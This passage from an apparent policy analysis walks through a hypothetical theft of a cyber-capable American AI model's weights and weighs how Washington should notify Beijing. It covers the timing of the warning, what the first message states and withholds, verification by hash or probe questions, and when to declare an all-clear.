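| 10 | Beijing acknowledges receipt | China's cybersecurity officials | None |
| 20 | A Chinese power company finds an intruder in its network | China's security leadership | China's domestic rules |
| 26 | Police in the third country seize the server | Police there, and the FBI | None |
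| 27 | Washington sends Beijing the server's address and technical details | Chinese network defenders | The promise of an update in the first notice |

American state laws barely apply, because the theft has injured nobody. The company's call to the FBI is voluntary, and a company worried about its share price might wait. If it waited for the EU deadline, Beijing could learn of the theft days after the attack on the power company. Under the framework by Gomez and colleagues, the loss of the weights would be grounds for international escalation at hour 3.

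#### Whether to tell a suspect

The hardest decision, between hours 5 and 9, is whether to tell Beijing, because China may have stolen the model weights. If it did, telling Beijing would reveal that the company has noticed the theft, and China might destroy evidence. If criminals, an insider or another state took the weights, China is a potential victim, and early notice could help protect it.

Suppose officials value an early notice at 10 if China is innocent, and put the cost of alerting it at 5 if China is guilty. If q is the probability that China is guilty, they should send the notice when

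10 × (1 − q) > 5 × q, or q < 2/3.

Officials should send the warning if they think there is a 40% chance that the recipient is guilty. The figures are invented, but the example shows that suspicion alone does not justify withholding a warning. The harm from alerting a guilty recipient also falls quickly, because a thief will notice when the company changes its passwords. Officials should wait a few hours only if investigators can use that time well.

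#### The first message

American officials can decide what to include in the first message by asking what would happen if the recipient were the thief. They would then leave out anything that would help a thief, even if an innocent government would find it useful.

| The message states | The message withholds |
|---|---|
| An unknown party has copied the weights of an advanced American model | The names of the company and the model |
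| The theft is confirmed, and the copy was complete about 15 hours ago | How the company discovered it |
| The model can break into computer networks with little human help | The specific flaws it can exploit, and how to get past its safeguards |
| The US government is not operating the copy and accuses nobody | Its list of suspects |
| The next update will come within 24 hours, and a named officer will take questions | The address of the server, until police have seized it |

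The server's address is a borderline case. The thief already knows it, but would learn from the message that investigators know it too, and could then erase the server. If China is innocent, it would want to block the address at once. Holding the address back for 18 hours makes the seizure more likely to succeed, but leaves Chinese networks exposed. If officials had evidence of an imminent attack from that server, they should send the address immediately and accept the risk of losing evidence.

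The Chinese government's first reply to a warning needs only to confirm that the right person has read it. In 1995, Norway told the Russian government about a planned rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. An acknowledgement from China's cybersecurity centre would therefore be better evidence that the right person has read the warning than one from an embassy.

#### Verification

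The Chinese government cannot inspect the American company's records, and the US government will not send China the model's weights. But it can provide a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file. The file cannot be reconstructed from the hash. If someone finds a copy and calculates the same hash from it, that would show that the copy is the file described in the notice.

Comparing hashes fails if the thief changes even one number in the model file, because the hash will then be completely different. Investigators could instead compare how the suspected copy answers a set of unusual questions. This test still works after small changes, but it gives Beijing some information about the model, and a thief could retrain the copy to answer differently. Washington might start with the hash and keep the questions for a joint investigation.

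The notice is first seriously tested at hour 20, when the intruder appears in the Chinese power company's network. The notice gives Beijing an innocent explanation for the intrusion, but a weak one, because a government planning an attack could have invented the theft in advance. Beijing's duty officer sends the technical traces over the channel and asks whether they match the stolen model. The Americans reply honestly that they don't know yet. At hour 27 the server's address lets Chinese engineers cut off the intruder. If the intrusion stops, Beijing has much better evidence that the notice was true.

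Even then, someone in China may have stolen the weights and attacked the power company to hide the theft, or the intruder may have had nothing to do with it. It is easier to verify that a theft took place than to identify who was behind it.

China would find it harder to warn the United States. If an unknown party stole a Chinese model, the company would have to tell officials who might fear blame, as local officials did in Wuhan, and those officials would have to pass the news to whoever operates the channel. The United States can only promise not to treat a prompt Chinese notice as an admission of wider failure, and keep that promise when the first notice arrives. Improving its own side of the channel would not fix the problem.

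#### The all-clear

Tide gauges can show that a tsunami has passed, but nothing can confirm that a stolen file no longer exists. If a server's records show that the thief made two further copies, police may find both and still miss a third on a disk that was never connected to that server.

The American government should therefore close its notification when the conditions it announced at the start have been met. It could require that investigators have traced every copy in the records, that no attack in the past 90 days fits the model, and that developers have fixed the flaws the model was known to exploit. The last condition matters most, because it reduces the danger even if a copy survives. The American government would send the all-clear to every government it had notified, since it has the company's evidence and issued the original message.

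Each country would still decide when to lift its own protective measures. China might keep its power companies on alert longer because it trusts the American evidence less or has older equipment to repair. If a copy turned up a year later, the United States would have to send a new notification instead of quietly correcting the old one, so that nobody kept relying on the all-clear.
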